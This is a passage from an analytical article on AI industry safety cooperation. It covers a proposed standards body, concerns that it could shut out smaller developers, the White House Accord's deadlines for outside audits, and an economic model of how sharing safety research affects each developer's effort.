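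The planned AI body would resemble FINRA less than the comparison suggests. American law requires almost every stockbroker who deals with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises FINRA. The AI body would have neither mandatory membership nor federal supervision, so a developer that disliked a test result could presumably leave. The companies have not said how the body would enforce its rules.

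Still, by certifying auditors, the body could create some of the demand for joint safety tests that regulators create in the drug industry.

### Does a joint standard shut out smaller rivals?

The three companies don't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or most developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The standards would apply to these developers later if their models were capable enough, a threshold the planned body would set. The body has not settled who may join or how.

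In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them. Other critics quoted in the Chinese summary fear that the standards will become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that a new organisation would solve the problem, because companies and politicians sometimes set up organisations to answer public concern.

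A standard could have this effect even if nobody intended it. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year. That is 0.025% of sales for a developer that sells $20 billion a year, but 5% for one that sells $100 million. SEMATECH's minimum dues likewise fell hardest on small chip makers. Exempting less capable models would help small companies at first, but they would have to start paying just as they became serious competitors. The danger is greatest if the companies that set the threshold already have models that meet it.

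The developers do not seem to have answered Gomez directly, but some of their arguments bear on his charge. Hassabis argues that the industry would have to provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and computing power. The companies also asked for government oversight before deciding to act alone. The Forum says it defines frontier models broadly to let more companies take part. These points explain why the leading companies would pay, but not why they should decide whom the rules cover. Giving smaller developers and outsiders a share of the votes would answer the charge better.

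In November 2026 Cohere itself signed a broader pledge, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", with Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and six other AI companies. Canada, France and four other countries also backed it. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and follow common technical standards. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce these promises, and that Google and Meta have not signed. Because the pledge is open to others, Cohere can accept common standards while objecting to a body that three of its rivals design.

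### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to put their own safety controls in order and to meet regularly on standards. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX met officials on 3 December to discuss carrying out the accord. The companies agreed to the following dates.

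| By | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce how it will set up controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls, and aim for an independent board committee to review whether the company is keeping to the Accord |

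The statement after the December meeting gave no date for a common standard, and each company appears to set its own minimum standards. The companies share no research under these commitments, and each arranges its own audit. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that misses a date faces embarrassment but no penalty.

The audits could still be useful. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules on who decides. An outside auditor is independent only if it can report bad news without losing its client. A body that certifies auditors could help, provided the audited companies do not control it.

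### Comparison with the 1992 model

The table matches each joint effort with the closest of Kamien, Muller and Zang's four arrangements. The developers mostly share information or set tests, and only the AI Safety Fund pools money specifically for research.

| Arrangement | What members share | Joint research money | Closest arrangement in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum's agreement on warnings | Some flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | None | Information-sharing venture, in part |
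| AI Safety Fund | Outside researchers' findings | A little over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists | Joint venture cartel, on a tiny scale |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's cross-tests | Test results on released models | None | Information-sharing venture of two firms |
| Jailbreak scale | A way of rating flaws | None | No cooperation, plus a common measure |
| Planned standards authority | Rules for tests, audits and accident reports | None announced, though industry might pay for testing | No cooperation, plus common standards |
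| White House Accord and Paris call | Promises about each company's own conduct | None | No cooperation, plus a common minimum |

Firms do the least research in the information-sharing venture. But the model assumes that members share everything, while AI developers share only part of what they know. In the two-developer example from the restated models, suppose sharing raises the spillover from 0.2 to 0.5 instead of 1, and each developer still sets its own budget.

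| | Effort each, no shared hazard | Effective safety, no shared hazard | Effort each, shared hazard of 0.4 | Effective safety, shared hazard of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spillover of 0.2 | 1.80 | 2.16 | 2.28 | 2.74 |
| Spillover of 0.5 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 2.10 | 3.15 |
| Spillover of 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 3.60 |

Without a shared hazard, developers are safer sharing half their results than sharing a fifth or all of them, because they still gain by doing better than their rivals. With a shared hazard, sharing everything is best. In both cases, developers put in less effort as they share more, so the Forum's agreement could be lowering its members' safety effort even if it makes their models safer.

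### What data would show whether effort changed

To find out whether joining the Frontier Model Forum changed developers' safety efforts, researchers would need to measure each developer's effort before and after it joined. The Forum's accounts of its work describe what members have agreed and published together, but don't give figures for what each spends on safety. The companies would also need to use the same definition of safety research. Otherwise, a company could raise its reported safety effort just by reclassifying work that also makes its models more useful.

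Counting each company's published safety papers would be easier but could mislead. The Forum expects to share some tools that are too sensitive to publish, so a member could publish less while doing and sharing more research.

Even complete figures on safety spending would be hard to interpret. Four of the six members joined at once in July 2023, when spending on AI was rising quickly across the industry. Researchers could compare them with Amazon and Meta, which joined later, and with developers that stayed out, such as Mistral and Cohere. But that is about as few companies as in the closest SEMATECH comparison, which gave no clear answer. The share of a developer's research spending that goes to safety would be more informative than the amount, which would probably have grown anyway. Researchers would also need to know what the developers had planned to spend before they joined, since companies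 that already took safety seriously may have been the most willing to join.
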